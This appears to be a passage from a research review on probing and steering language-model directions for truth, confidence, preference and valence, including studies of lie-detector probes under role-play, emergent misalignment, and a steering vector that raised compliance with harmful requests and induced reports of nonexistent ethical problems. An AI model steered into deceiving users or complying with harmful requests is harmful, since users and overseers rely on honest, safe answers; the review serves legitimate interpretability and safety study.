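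We also have to check that the model still works. At high strengths, the models in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* gave incoherent answers that were neither "yes" nor "no". Tiwari and colleagues required the output to remain "True" or "False". This catches incoherent answers, but a model that answered "True" to everything would pass. They therefore also measured the change in the probabilities of all possible next words, which was small (a KL divergence of 0.11 nats for the shared features). Accuracy on unrelated questions would be another good check.

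Finally, the effect should grow with the size of the push, at least until the push is large enough to damage the model. It helps to report the size relative to a typical activation, because activations get longer with depth. In Jayabahu's Gemma model, their median length was 83 at layer 8 and 860 at layer 40. A push of 40 is almost half the median length at layer 8 but less than 5% of the median at layer 40.

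Jayabahu counts a change as steering only if it grows steadily with the size of the push, goes the right way when the experimenter chooses the sign of each push according to the true bit, and doesn't also appear when the push has the same sign on every trial. In one test, a moderate push raised the rate of truthful answers to rivals from 21.1% to 26.4%, which was nominally significant. With a push twice as large, the rate was only 21.7%, so Jayabahu didn't count the increase as steering.

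A steady dose response can still be too weak to matter. *Located but Not Releasable* (2026) reports steering at a site where the researchers had already verified a causal effect. The effect grew steadily with the dose but never became large enough to release the behaviour they were looking for.

### When a good readout fails to steer

A failure to steer is weaker evidence than it may seem. In *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-million-parameter model on a number puzzle, such as reaching 425 from 3, 6, 10, 10, 50 and 75. The model can go back to an earlier step when it gets stuck. By the end of a solution, linear probes predicted whether the answer would be right, with an AUROC of about 0.94.

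Nwadike and colleagues then tried to improve the model's answers on 256 new puzzles by steering its attention heads. Steering along the difference in means corrected five wrong answers and made four right ones wrong. Steering all 22 heads along a probe's direction corrected three and made seven wrong. They also optimised a vector directly to make correct final answers more likely, and steering with it corrected five and made three wrong. Varying the token, the component and the strength didn't produce a consistent improvement either.

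Other attempts have had similar results. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tried seven ways of choosing a direction or adapter to raise a model's success rate, and none had a consistent effect on new questions. One raised the reward during training but did no better on 12 new tasks than a random direction of the same size. In *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, the probe's confidence about a case did not correlate with the effect of steering on that case (r = −0.002).

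These results are discouraging for anyone who wants to make models more accurate by steering. They are weaker evidence about whether models use their judgments, because a judgment that an answer is wrong doesn't contain the right answer. In the puzzle, 6 × 75 = 450 leads to a dead end. If the model relies on a signal that it is on the right track, strengthening that signal should make it pursue the dead end longer, but wouldn't help it find 10 × 50 − 75 = 425. A better test would be whether steering changes how often the model goes back from dead ends and from promising steps. Nwadike and colleagues found that steering changed how often the model went back, though not in a way that resembled better reasoning.

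A direction that works well for reading the model's judgment may also work poorly for changing it. In the earlier example with two entries, the difference in means is (2, 1), but the best probe points along (2, −1). Steering along the probe lowers the second entry, even though true statements have higher values there on average. This moves the activation to a region where activations for true statements are rare. This may partly explain why Marks and Tegmark found that the difference in means had more effect on outputs than the directions of other probes.

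In Jayabahu's game, steering along the direction that tracked the truth better changed behaviour less. At layer 32 of the instructed Gemma model, steering along the truth direction from the mixed trials moved the rate of truthful answers to rivals between 37% and 52% when the bit was 1. The direction from ally trials alone, whose scores followed the prescribed answer, moved the same rate between 16% and 93%. This second direction may have more effect because it is closer to the model's decision about what to say. If so, choosing the direction that steers best would favour one that encodes the model's answer over one that encodes its judgment. At layer 40 of 42, neither direction had much effect.

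If we have instructed the model to agree with the user, changing its judgment may not change its reply. We therefore need to measure an outcome that depends on the judgment, such as whether the model retracts an answer it has just given. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) trained a probe for correctness on unrelated datasets and found that models retract an answer only when the probe indicates that they believe it is wrong. Steering along the belief direction changed how often they retracted. Because the probe's training did not involve retraction, this result is harder to explain by a direction that simply favours one word.

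### Testing all four conditions together

Steering mainly tests use, one of the four conditions that Herrmann and Levinstein set for a belief-like representation. Mendozza and Søgaard tested all four with linear probes on the residual stream and on individual attention heads.

| Condition | Result |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | Strong sensitivity to truth in large models |
| Use | Steering along the probes' directions reliably changes behaviour |
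| Coherence | Moderate across models |
| Uniformity | Training on diverse data gives truth directions that are consistent across domains |

The results were particularly encouraging for single attention heads. Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that the results support attributing beliefs to language models on some standard philosophical accounts of belief, such as minimal functionalism, which identifies a belief by the role it plays.

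This is better evidence than a high probe score alone, since a direction for sentence length would be unlikely to do well on all four conditions. Coherence is the weakest result, and it matters a lot because if a readout classifies both a claim and its negation as true, it is hard to tell what the model's verdict is.

The result of this test supports the claim that changing the activations changes behaviour. To show that the model normally relies on the direction, we would also need ablation or patching with values from the model's own runs. A reliable change in behaviour also may not be an improvement, as Ying and colleagues showed by steering along their most general truth direction.

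High accuracy doesn't show whether a probe tracks the model's judgment or the truth, because the two differ only where the model is mistaken. Those mistakes would also make a good steering test. If the model confidently believes that Sydney is Australia's capital, pushing the activation towards "false" along a direction for its judgment should make the model less willing to rely on that claim, for example when it plans a trip to the Australian parliament.

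## Directions reported to carry confidence, preference and endorsement

Researchers have proposed directions for several things that resemble a model's own judgment: how likely its answer is to be right, whether its current approach is working, whether it endorses a statement, and which of two tasks it prefers. Steering along some of these directions has strong effects. But each direction comes from one kind of example, and a simpler variable could explain much of each result.

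### Confidence before the answer

A model's activations predict fairly well whether it will answer a question correctly, before it has written a word. Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, showed this with six open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. They asked open-ended trivia questions, recorded the activation at the last token of each question, and then let the model answer. Their "in-advance correctness direction" is the difference between the mean activation for questions the model went on to answer correctly and the mean for those it got wrong. They chose the layer using 10,000 held-out trivia questions, which gave layer 14 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B but layer 76 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B.

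They then applied the trivia direction to other kinds of question without refitting it.

| Questions | Example | AUROC across the six models |
|---|---|---|
| New trivia | What are the four holy books of Hinduism called? | 0.73–0.83 |
| Cities | In which country is Hungerford? | 0.73–0.88 |
| Birth years | When was Thabo Mbeki born? | 0.68–0.83 |
| Simple arithmetic | What is 5 plus 2? | 0.78–0.86 |
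| Olympic medals | Who won men's team gymnastics in 1948? | 0.59–0.77 |
| Mathematical word problems | How many clips did Natalia sell in two months? | 0.50–0.60 |

To check whether the direction only detects which topics are easy, the researchers trained a classifier on text embeddings from a separate OpenAI model. These embeddings hold no information about the answering model's state. The classifier beat the direction on new trivia in five of the six models, but it transferred much worse. On cities, for example, its AUROC was only 0.66 to 0.71. The activations therefore contain something useful that the text embeddings lack. Asking the models to state their confidence as a percentage also usually worked worse than the direction, although Llama 3.3 70B's stated confidence was the better predictor on simple arithmetic (0.913 against 0.835).

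The activations do seem to hold some information about word problems. A classifier based on a direction fitted to word problems was right about them 65% to 67% of the time, compared with 50% for the trivia direction. A plausible explanation for the gap is that success at trivia depends on whether the model has stored a fact, while success at a word problem depends on steps the model hasn't taken yet.

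Some models replied "I don't know" although the prompt asked for a specific answer. Questions that got this reply scored lower along the direction than questions the models tried and failed to answer, so Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues suggest that the direction captures confidence. However, they counted "I don't know" as a wrong answer when they fitted the direction, which pushes such questions towards lower scores and weakens this evidence. They also didn't steer along the direction, whereas Ferrando and colleagues steered with their feature for unknown names and made a model decline to answer.

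A high score on the birth-year questions may just mean that the person is famous, or more generally that the question is easy for any model. Among the questions Mistral 7B answered correctly, those about Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein had the highest scores, while the one about the actor Jim Carter had one of the lowest. Ashuach and colleagues found that another model's activations often predict success about as well as the model's own, which supports this reading.

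In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) tested the second possibility on about 4,000 competition maths problems, using students' results to measure human difficulty. They fitted linear probes at the end of the prompt, one for human difficulty and another for the model's own success rate. The probes' predictions had a rank correlation with the true values of 0.83 to 0.87 for human difficulty, but only 0.40 to 0.64 for the success rate. A probe fitted to a model's successes could therefore easily pick up how hard people find the question.

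But that can't be all it picks up, because the probes for the model's success predicted its failures better than the human ratings did. For GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, the correlation for success rate fell from 0.58 to 0.40 as the model reasoned for longer, while the correlation for human difficulty hardly changed. The drop may be partly noise, since Lugoloobi and colleagues estimated this model's success rate from five attempts per problem. Plausibly, the activation at the end of a prompt is also less informative when the model still has much of its reasoning to do.

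### Calibrated and stated confidence

*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (Miao and Ungar, 2026) reports that stated confidence and accuracy have nearly perpendicular directions. Its main example is the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, which has not been trained to follow instructions. The model answered each question 50 times without any mention of confidence, and a linear probe predicted how often it was right. At layer 21, the probe's score had a correlation of 0.80 with the success rate across groups of questions with similar scores. In a separate prompt, the model rated its confidence without answering, and another probe predicted the rating. The two probe directions had a cosine similarity below 0.04 at every layer.

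Such a low cosine doesn't show that the two scores are unrelated. In the earlier example with two entries, the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) are perpendicular, but the scores along them correlate at 0.8 within each group. To know whether calibrated and stated confidence are separate in the model, we'd have to correlate the two scores on the same activations.

The angle between the confidence and accuracy directions also depends on the method and the prompt. When Miao and Ungar used differences in means instead of probes, the cosine reached +0.26 at layer 21. When they asked the model to solve the problem and rate its confidence in one reply, the cosine fell to −0.63 at layer 15. In that setting, moving an activation towards higher stated confidence also moves it towards the activations of questions the model tends to get wrong.

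Steering a model along the direction for stated confidence changes the confidence it reports. On mathematics problems, Mistral-7B's average confidence rating was 65% without steering, 23% with negative steering and 99% with positive steering. A direction derived from mathematics problems also changed ratings on trivia, moving Llama-3.1-8B's average from 24% down to 6% or up to 77%. The directions were constructed by asking each question with 11 prompts that called for different degrees of confidence, then contrasting the activations behind high and low ratings of the same question. Comparing ratings of the same question removes the effect of its topic but not of the prompt, so the direction may partly encode an instruction to sound confident.

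The accuracy probe seems closer to an internal verdict, but its labels don't distinguish guesses from firmly held wrong answers. The success rate is zero whether the model gives a different wrong answer each time or says "Sydney" all 50 times, though the model has a firm judgment only in the second case. If the probe scores both kinds of question equally low, it measures the chance of being right, and we'd need another readout for how firmly the model holds its view.

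### Being on the right track

In reinforcement learning, the value of a situation is the reward an agent can expect from then on. *The Value Axis* (Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey, 2026) looked for something similar in Qwen3-8B, using 300 guessing games. In each game, a player rewrites paragraphs to satisfy a hidden criterion, such as including a dash, and learns only whether each attempt succeeded. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the player's moves so that the researchers could decide when the player would work out the criterion. The researchers then took the first paragraph the player wrote after working it out and found the point where it satisfied the criterion, such as the dash in "I just ate a sandwich – and I absolutely loved it". The value axis is the mean activation on the tokens after that point minus the mean on the tokens before it, averaged over games.

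On games with 25 new criteria, the axis separated the two groups of tokens with an AUROC above 0.95 at layers 21 and 22, and the researchers used layer 21 for most other experiments. This result is less impressive than it looks, because the tokens after the dash also come later in the paragraph in both the training and test games, so a direction for position in a paragraph could do well too. We could separate the two explanations by splitting paragraphs at similar places in games where the player has guessed wrong.

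The results on other tasks are harder to explain by position. Qwen3-8B made 4,550 attempts at problems from the AIME, a mathematics competition. About 35% of the attempts contained a phrase such as "Wait" or "Let me recheck", which the researchers counted as backtracking. These attempts had lower average scores than attempts of similar length without one, and the score dropped sharply just before the model backtracked. The researchers also asked the model whether its answer was correct. The average score on the ten tokens before its reply separated confident from unconfident cases with an AUROC above 0.75.

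Steering along the axis passed the reversed-question test. A positive push made the model more likely to say "yes" when asked whether a partial solution would succeed, and less likely to say "yes" when asked whether it would fail. The positive push also reduced backtracking. On 225 programming problems, it made the model write shorter solutions with fewer comments, while a negative push made the model write long comments explaining its thinking.

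The success axis responds to errors in code, as I'd expect, but it may also respond partly to how natural or readable the text is, which usually goes together with being on the right track. Jiang and colleagues compared correct solutions with several altered versions. Shuffling the lines lowered the score most (by 1.05 standard deviations), followed by shortening every variable name to a single letter (0.69). Bugs and syntax errors had smaller effects, even though renaming variables doesn't stop a program from working.

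Jiang and colleagues also tested whether training can change what the axis responds to. They trained 50 versions of the model to pick one particular word from a list, using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which shows a model pairs of responses and makes the preferred one more likely. The target word scored highest on the axis in 21% of trials before training, about what we'd expect by chance, and in 36.2% afterwards. The models' choices changed much more, from picking the target word 27% of the time to 88%, so the axis can't be the main thing that determines the choice.

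The effect also carried over to an unrelated task. When the researchers told a trained model to use its preferred word in function and variable names, it wrote shorter code with fewer comments, much as it did under positive steering. Other words had no such effect, and words that a model had learned to avoid had the opposite effect.

A second direction from the same games behaves more like a preference. The "boundary axis" contrasts the paragraph in which the player first succeeds with the paragraph the player writes next, after receiving approval. Adding it to an option in the user's prompt made the untrained model pick that option in 44.1% of trials, up from 37.7%. Adding the value axis did not increase how often the model picked the option. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the boundary axis represents how good something is, while the value axis represents the assistant's confidence in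 what it is doing.

That confidence may include expected approval as well as expected correctness. Among real users' prompts, "is Taiwan China?" had one of the lowest scores, and requests to extract facts from a supplied text had some of the highest. The researchers found no such pattern in the base model. A low score doesn't necessarily reflect uncertainty about the facts, because a model can encode a lot of information about Taiwan and still have learned that people often object to its answers.

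### Endorsing a statement

*A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models* (Lu, Song and Wang, 2025) proposes that one direction represents both what a model considers good and what it accepts as true. The researchers gave Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct 175 statements about values, such as "Abortion should be a legal option." The model responded by choosing A (support) or B (opposition), or by giving a rating from 0 to 9. The researchers took the activation at the last token of the prompt and computed the first principal component over 134 of the statements, chosen so that the model supported about half of them.

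They chose layer 28 of 48 because the components from the two answer formats were most similar there, with a correlation of 0.761 between their entries. The component, which they call the Valence-Assent Axis ("valence" means how good or bad something is), explained 26.3% of the variance in the activations. Its scores had a correlation of 0.892 with the model's choices, and no other component had a correlation above 0.3.

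The claim that good and true share this axis depends largely on two other tasks. In one, the model classified words such as "gain" and "loss" as positive or negative. In the other, it judged statements about the alphabet, such as that "a" comes before "b". Lu and colleagues found that scores on each task's first principal component correlated with scores along the original axis, at 0.964 for the words and 0.995 for the alphabet statements.

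These numbers make the directions look more alike than they are. The directions themselves had similarities of only 0.556 and 0.640, which would correspond to angles of roughly 56 and 50 degrees. To see how scores can agree so well along different directions, let c be the cosine between the original axis and the alphabet component. Let σ₁ be the spread of the alphabet activations along their own component, and σ₂ their spread along the part of the original axis that is perpendicular to it. Then

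correlation of scores = c / √( c² + (1 − c²)(σ₂/σ₁)² ).

With c = 0.64 and σ₁ twelve times as large as σ₂, the correlation is 0.995. Statements about the alphabet differ little except in their letters and whether they are right, so their activations could plausibly vary mostly along one line. Any direction with a reasonable component along that line would then give almost the same scores. Still, a similarity of 0.64 is far above what two random directions would have in a space with thousands of dimensions, so the tasks seem to share something.

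On the alphabet task, the component's scores predicted the model's own answers better than they predicted the truth in seven of eight models. For Qwen2.5-3B, which got 69% of the statements right, the AUROC was 0.999 for its answers and 0.719 for the truth. Qwen2.5-72B was the exception, with 0.938 for its answers and 0.999 for the truth, although it answered only 78% of the statements correctly. If the component encodes the model's judgment, its scores should reflect the model's mistakes, as they do in the smaller models, but they would also do so if the component encoded the answer the model is about to give.

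### Could it be the coming "yes" or "no"?

The activation comes from the token directly before the answer, so the axis might represent only the next word, but steering results make the simplest version of this explanation unlikely. Lu and colleagues took the axis from the A-or-B format and used it to steer the model while it gave ratings from 0 to 9. Steering in the positive direction raised the ratings. It also made the model judge news headlines as more positive, both on a rating scale and in a format where M meant positive and N meant negative. A direction that represented only the letter A or the word "yes" couldn't have these effects.

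In every format, the push made whichever answer stood for approval more likely. The direction could therefore encode a more abstract answer, "respond positively", that the model converts into a letter or a digit at later layers. Reversing the scale so that 0 means full support wouldn't distinguish this from endorsement, because the model could convert the same positive response into a 0. Asking whether the statement is wrong would be a better test.

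In the test with neutral words, the model had to choose between two words after a string of meaningless letters. Steering had no clear effect on pairs such as "apple" and "banana", with an estimated slope of 0.03, so it doesn't change all choices indiscriminately. On pairs such as "correct" and "incorrect", the slope was 0.795, even though the prompt contained no claim to judge. Steering that makes the model prefer the word "correct" in this case could also make it answer "right" instead of "wrong" in the alphabet task without changing its verdict.

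The strongest evidence that the axis affects more than the choice between "yes" and "no" comes from experiments in which the model explains its reasoning before it answers. When Lu and colleagues steered the model towards accepting that "ice" comes before "house" in the dictionary, it wrote that "i" comes before "h" and concluded that "ice" comes first. Similar steering led it to emphasise either the differences between toads and frogs or their shared classification, depending on the direction. So the axis influences which arguments the model produces before its final answer. It is still unclear whether steering changes the model's judgment or makes it argue for a given position, as a lawyer would.

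### Preferences between tasks

One advantage of having a model choose between two tasks is that neither option has to mean "yes". The preference vector is the direction of a probe that Gilg and colleagues fitted to task utilities in Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B. The probe predicted these utilities better than probes on text embeddings did. That alone doesn't prove that the vector represents a preference, because the model's activations could also just describe the tasks better than the embeddings do.

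Gilg and colleagues changed the model's preference while keeping the task the same. They paired each of 500 harmful requests with a harmless one on the same topic and inserted a reply that carried out the request. When Gemma acted as the ordinary assistant, its score was 4.52 lower for the harmful reply than for the harmless one. When the prompt cast it as an evil character, the score was 1.15 higher for the harmful reply. The difference for the text-embedding baseline went from −3.23 to −1.01, so it stayed negative.

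This is good evidence, but the clear reversal appeared only in Gemma, and only with activations taken from the reply. The difference shrank towards zero without changing sign in Gemma at the end of the user's request and in Qwen at both positions. The text baseline can also reverse on other material. Its scores for true and false statements switched places when a prompt told the model to lie.

Smaller edits gave more consistent results in both models. In one experiment, the researchers changed a single sentence in a ten-sentence biography, for example from a fascination with talks about AI to a dislike of them. They then ranked 50 tasks by how much the change raised each task's score. The matching task ranked first in 36 of 40 comparisons in Gemma and 26 of 28 in Qwen. The vector can't be encoding only a description of the task, because the tasks stayed the same, but it could be responding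 to a match between the task and the biography.

The researchers steered Gemma at layer 23 by adding the vector to the tokens of one task and subtracting it from the tokens of the other. With a vector 6% as long as the average activation, Gemma chose the task with the added vector about 99% of the time. Reversing the signs lowered that task's share to about 1%, and random directions had no effect. The same methods didn't produce a comparable effect in Qwen, so for Qwen we have a good readout but no evidence that it controls choices.

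When the researchers applied a positive push to the harmless task, the evil character chose that task. This is evidence against the vector representing compliance with the prompt instead of a preference, because a push toward compliance should make the character choose the harmful task wherever it is applied. The vector might also just make a task more prominent in the context. Gilg and colleagues don't exclude this, and I think it is the most serious rival explanation of the steering result. It would explain why the model picks whichever task receives the push, though it wouldn't easily explain the reversal under the evil character.

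Other effects suggest that the vector isn't specific to choices between tasks. It separated true statements from false ones by 1.9 standard deviations in Gemma and 1.27 in Qwen, which would correspond to AUROCs of about 0.91 and 0.82 if the scores were normally distributed. The baseline on text embeddings did about as well, so the separation doesn't show that the vector represents the model's verdict. In 49% of trials, subtracting the vector from a passage about routine business led Gemma to report nonexistent ethical problems. Adding it to all tokens raised compliance with harmful requests from 0% to 65%.

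Gilg and colleagues also found several probes perpendicular to the vector that predict preferences. The vector doesn't work for every character. When they made Qwen sadistic through training rather than a prompt, the assistant's vector had a correlation of −0.10 with the new preferences.

### Valence that leaves no trace in the text

All the interventions described so far were active while the model answered or processed the options. In *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, Berg and Kaiser (2026) switched the steering off before the model chose. They found their direction without labelling any choices. It is the difference between the mean activations on short passages about pleasant states, such as relief, and unpleasant ones, such as dread, after removing the ten main directions along which activations on neutral passages vary. They applied it at the middle layer of seven open models.

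In each session, a model "visits" two places with meaningless names, such as Zone K7 and Zone M2, six times each and writes a few sentences about every visit. The researchers steer the model only during its visits to one zone, then ask which zone it would like to continue in. If the steering was positive, the model tends to choose the steered zone, but this could be because it has just written pleasant things about that zone, such as that birds sing there.

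To remove this explanation, Berg and Kaiser had the model write all its descriptions without steering. They then ran the same text through the model again and steered only on the passages about one zone. A model stores vectors for every token it has processed, called keys and values, and later tokens draw on them through the attention step. So the text was identical in all conditions, and only the stored vectors differed. For each version they computed

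m = log P(steered zone) − log P(other zone),

and the effect of the hidden valence is the value of m with steering minus its value without. In OLMo-2-32B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, this effect rose steadily with the strength and sign of the push, and random directions of the same length had much smaller effects.

The effect was robust in five of the seven models, but not in Qwen3-32B or Gemma-3-27B. It reversed in all five when the question was which zone the model would rather avoid, which rules out a simple tendency to name the steered zone. Directions for other contrasts, such as indoor against outdoor, had smaller effects than the valence direction in these models.

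In OLMo-2-32B, the effect was nearly absent in the base model and emerged mainly during DPO, but the valence directions from different stages of training were almost identical. It seems that the base model could already represent pleasant and unpleasant states, and that later training caused these representations to affect its choices.

It is less clear whose valence this is. In another version, the text described visits by a person called Maya. Steering during her visits moved the model's own choice about as much as steering during the model's visits, with ratios between 0.99 and 1.08 in the three models tested. The model's prediction for Sam, who had never been to either zone, moved at least as much as its own choice. Berg and Kaiser conclude that the valence becomes mainly a property of the zone. The direction may therefore give a label a good or bad association that applies to anyone,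 without representing what the model itself prefers.

In one experiment on the model's response to its own state, researchers gave OLMo-2-32B a tool that removed the steering, without telling it what the steering did. It used the tool on about 35% of turns under strong negative steering, 21% under weaker negative steering, 4% to 5% under positive steering, and 7% under random steering. It didn't use a tool to get positive steering significantly more often (13.5% of conversations) than it used the same tool without any steering (10%). Negative steering also changes the text the model writes, so the experiment doesn't show whether the model was responding to that text or to its hidden state.

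### One variable or several

| Direction | Data and method | Model and layer | Main result | Intervention | Strongest rival reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-advance correctness | Right and wrong trivia answers; difference in means | Six models; layer varies | AUROC 0.73–0.88 on cities, 0.50–0.60 on word problems | None | Familiar subject or easy question |
| Calibrated confidence | Success over 50 attempts; linear probe | Qwen2.5-7B, layer 21 | Correlation of 0.80 with grouped success rates | None along this direction | Difficulty of the question |
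| Stated confidence | High and low ratings; difference in means | Three models, layers 21–27 | Transfers from mathematics to trivia | Moves Mistral's average rating between 23% and 99% | Instruction to sound confident |
| Value axis | Tokens before and after success in guessing games; difference in means | Qwen3-8B, layer 21 | AUROC above 0.95 on new criteria | Changes backtracking and stated confidence | Natural, readable text |
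| Valence-Assent Axis | Statements about values; first principal component | Qwen2.5-14B, layer 28 | Correlation of 0.892 with the model's choices | Changes ratings and arguments | A positive response about to be given |
| Preference vector | Utilities from choices between tasks; linear probe | Gemma-3-27B, best readout at layer 32, steering at 23; also Qwen-3.5-122B | Correlations of 0.87 and 0.94 with utilities | Moves Gemma's choices between 1% and 99% | Prominence of the task |
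| Hidden valence | Pleasant and unpleasant passages; difference in means | Seven models, middle layer | Robust effect in five models | Changes later choices with identical text | Good or bad association with a label |

One variable might underlie most of these rows, a general sense that something is good, right or going well. True statements and tasks the model likes both score high on the preference vector. Training a model to prefer a word raises that word's score on the value axis, and the effect of hidden valence appears during the same kind of training. Alternatively, each direction could combine a shared part with a part specific to its own data. If two directions have equal length and share a component g, and their remaining parts are at right angles to g and to each other, their cosine is the fraction of each direction's squared length that comes from g. A cosine of 0.64 would then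 mean that 64% of the squared length is shared. That would be enough for steering along one direction to affect the other's task, even though the two aren't the same variable.

The evidence against a single variable is about as strong. In Qwen3-8B, the value axis changes stated confidence but doesn't make an option more attractive, while the boundary axis does make it more attractive. In Gemma-3-27B, the preference vector controls choices almost completely, but hidden valence has no robust effect on choices. However, these two experiments applied steering at different times, so that comparison isn't decisive. Stated and calibrated confidence can also point in opposite directions when a model solves a problem and rates itself in the same reply.

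We can't settle this by comparing the published directions, because most come from different models, and a direction in one model has no meaning in another. Someone would have to fit all the directions in the same model, at the same layers and tokens. Gemma-3-27B would be a convenient choice, because the studies of the preference vector, hidden valence and confidence after an answer all used it.

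The examples would need to separate variables that usually go together. One pair could be "The Titanic sank", which is true but bad, and "All the Titanic's passengers survived", which is false but would be good. If there is only one variable, every direction should rank them in the same order. If the directions for confidence and endorsement rank the true statement higher and those for preference and valence rank the good one higher, there are at least two variables. Another pair could be a task that the model dislikes but is doing well and one that it likes but is failing at.

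For directions u and v, and activations with covariance matrix Σ, the correlation between the scores is

uᵀΣv / √( uᵀΣu · vᵀΣv ).

This is more informative than the cosine if we compute it within groups of statements that have the same truth value and are equally good or bad. Otherwise, differences between the groups could make it high, as in the alphabet task.

Steering would allow a stricter test, in which we push along each direction in turn and measure stated confidence, backtracking, agreement with a statement, and the choice between tasks each time. If all the directions affect these outcomes through one variable, small pushes should change them in fixed proportions. For example, if a push along the preference vector changes choices by 8 percentage points and stated confidence by 2, a push along the value axis that changes stated confidence by 2 should also change choices by 8. If choices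 don't change, the two directions don't act through the same variable.

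## Other variables that can pass for the judgment

Even if several of these directions act through one variable, that variable could be something other than the model's judgment, such as how probable the text is, whether a reply follows instructions, or what a character in the prompt believes. These usually match the judgment, since an assistant's true answers also tend to be the most probable ones and the ones that best follow instructions.

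### Characters who reject the facts

*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* contains many examples in which these variables don't match the truth. The researchers wrote short prompts for 15 characters who reject established facts, including a flat-earther, a Harry Potter wizard and a medieval physician. Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B each answered 1,486 questions twice, once as the ordinary assistant and once in character, which gave 8,916 responses. For example, when asked whether the 1969 Moon landing took place on a film set, the assistant says the landing was real, and the conspiracy theorist says the government filmed it in Hollywood.

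The researchers then tested eight linear probes from earlier work, along with a version of one of them that they adapted to chats. On Llama's responses, six of these nine probes had AUROCs between 0.86 and 0.94. But every true answer followed the assistant's prompt and every false one followed a character's prompt, so a probe could achieve this by detecting the prompt alone. To prevent this, the researchers inserted both answers after the same character's prompt. One probe's AUROC then fell from 0.901 to 0.328. (It scored 0.991 when both answers followed the assistant's prompt, so inserting text wasn't the problem in itself.)

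After a conspiracy theorist's prompt, a true answer is both improbable and contrary to the prompt. The researchers suspected that the probes were tracking variables like an answer's probability or its compliance with the prompt, so they built three tests that each separate truth from one such variable.

| Variable | Set-up | True answer | False answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | A game has mostly rewarded wrong answers for 16 rounds and now asks whether 11 is prime | Yes (improbable) | No (probable) |
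| Character's belief | The model plays Nora, who privately thinks that 7 × 6 is 13 but may answer either way | 42 | 13 |
| Compliance | The prompt asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets | (13) | [11] |

The next table gives the AUROCs for Llama and describes each probe by its training examples. The probes in the first two rows build on those of Marks and Tegmark and of Bürger and colleagues.

| Training examples | Own prompts | Same character prompt | Likelihood | Character's belief | Compliance |
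|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false facts as plain text | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
| The same facts in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Facts after instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Facts after instructions to be honest or untruthful | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.588 | 1.000 | 0.069 |
| Role-play with a motive to deceive | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
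| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| Replies that repeat or contradict the prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| "Yes" and "no" to "Are you a helpful AI?" | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.791 | 1.000 | 0.046 |
| "Yes" and "no" to "Are you being deceptive?" | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.643 | 0.000 | 0.956 |
| New probe: facts and disobedient answers | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

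Every earlier probe scored below 0.5 on at least one of the three tests, most often compliance. An AUROC of 0.032 on that test means the probe nearly always ranked wrong answers in the requested format above right answers in the wrong format. The only earlier probe that did well on compliance had the worst possible score on the character's belief.

The researchers trained a new probe to avoid these problems. They started with true and false statements about cities, Spanish words and chemical symbols, then added questions with an instruction to give the wrong answer. For example, they told the model to answer "No" to everything and then asked whether oxygen has the symbol O. The training data contain both possible replies, each labeled only by whether it is factually correct, so the obedient reply to these questions is always labeled false.

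Moving the plain-text probe from the last word of the statement to the marker that ends the model's turn raised its AUROC on the characters from 0.628 to 0.900, but its AUROC on the compliance test was still only 0.164. Adding the disobedient answers solved that problem.

The researchers acknowledge that the perfect score on compliance is unsurprising, because they designed the training data to separate compliance from truth. The score of 0.976 under the characters' prompts is more informative, because the training data contained no such characters. The new probe also averaged at least 0.900 on both Gemma models, but it did worse in some tests, scoring only 0.693 on Gemma 3 with both answers under the wizard's prompt.

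A probe can pass all three tests without tracking the model's own judgment. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe scored at least 0.990 on each test and 1.000 on the characters' own responses, but only 0.171 when both answers followed the same character's prompt. Some other variable must have caused this reversal, and the researchers haven't identified it.

### Whose belief to read

The labels in this study come from the default belief, the ordinary assistant's consistent stance, so a probe that classifies the conspiracy theorist's answer as true counts as wrong. One could object that the theorist's belief is the right target while the model is playing the theorist, because that belief guides the reply. Under Herrmann and Levinstein's condition of use, it may qualify as the model's belief better than the default belief does.

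The researchers chose the assistant's belief for safety reasons, since a false answer can harm a user whether or not the model gave it in character. This justifies wanting a detector of falsehoods, but it doesn't establish which belief is the model's own. For that, we would need to know whether the assistant's verdict persists while the model plays someone else.

*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* tested this with ten historical figures, such as Darwin, and five general types from past eras. The researchers wrote false statements that each person would have believed, for example that a "luminiferous aether" carries light. They scored the statements with a truth probe, on a scale where 0 is the average false statement and 1 the average true one. They also had the model assert each claim, then either challenged the model ("Are you sure?") or asked it a question whose answer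 depended on the claim.

Some models learned a character from 300 sample answers, and others went through longer character training. For comparison, the researchers studied emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow harmful data, such as bad medical advice, makes a model misbehave much more broadly. The table shows the results for Llama 3.3 70B.

| Training | Rise in truth score | Defends the claim | Reasons from the claim |
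|---|---|---|---|
| 300 answers in character | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Longer character training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

(The last row isn't strictly comparable because it uses different statements. Its truth score comes from falsehoods about historical atrocities.)

Prompting a model to play a character also changed the truth scores very little. So when a model plays Darwin after a prompt or light training, the assistant's verdict seems to stay the same, and the model usually gives up Darwin's claims when someone questions them. The assistant's belief is then a reasonable target. After deeper training, the assistant's verdict may have moved towards the character's. A researcher would have to ask the trained model for its default belief again, because labels from the original model could be out of date.

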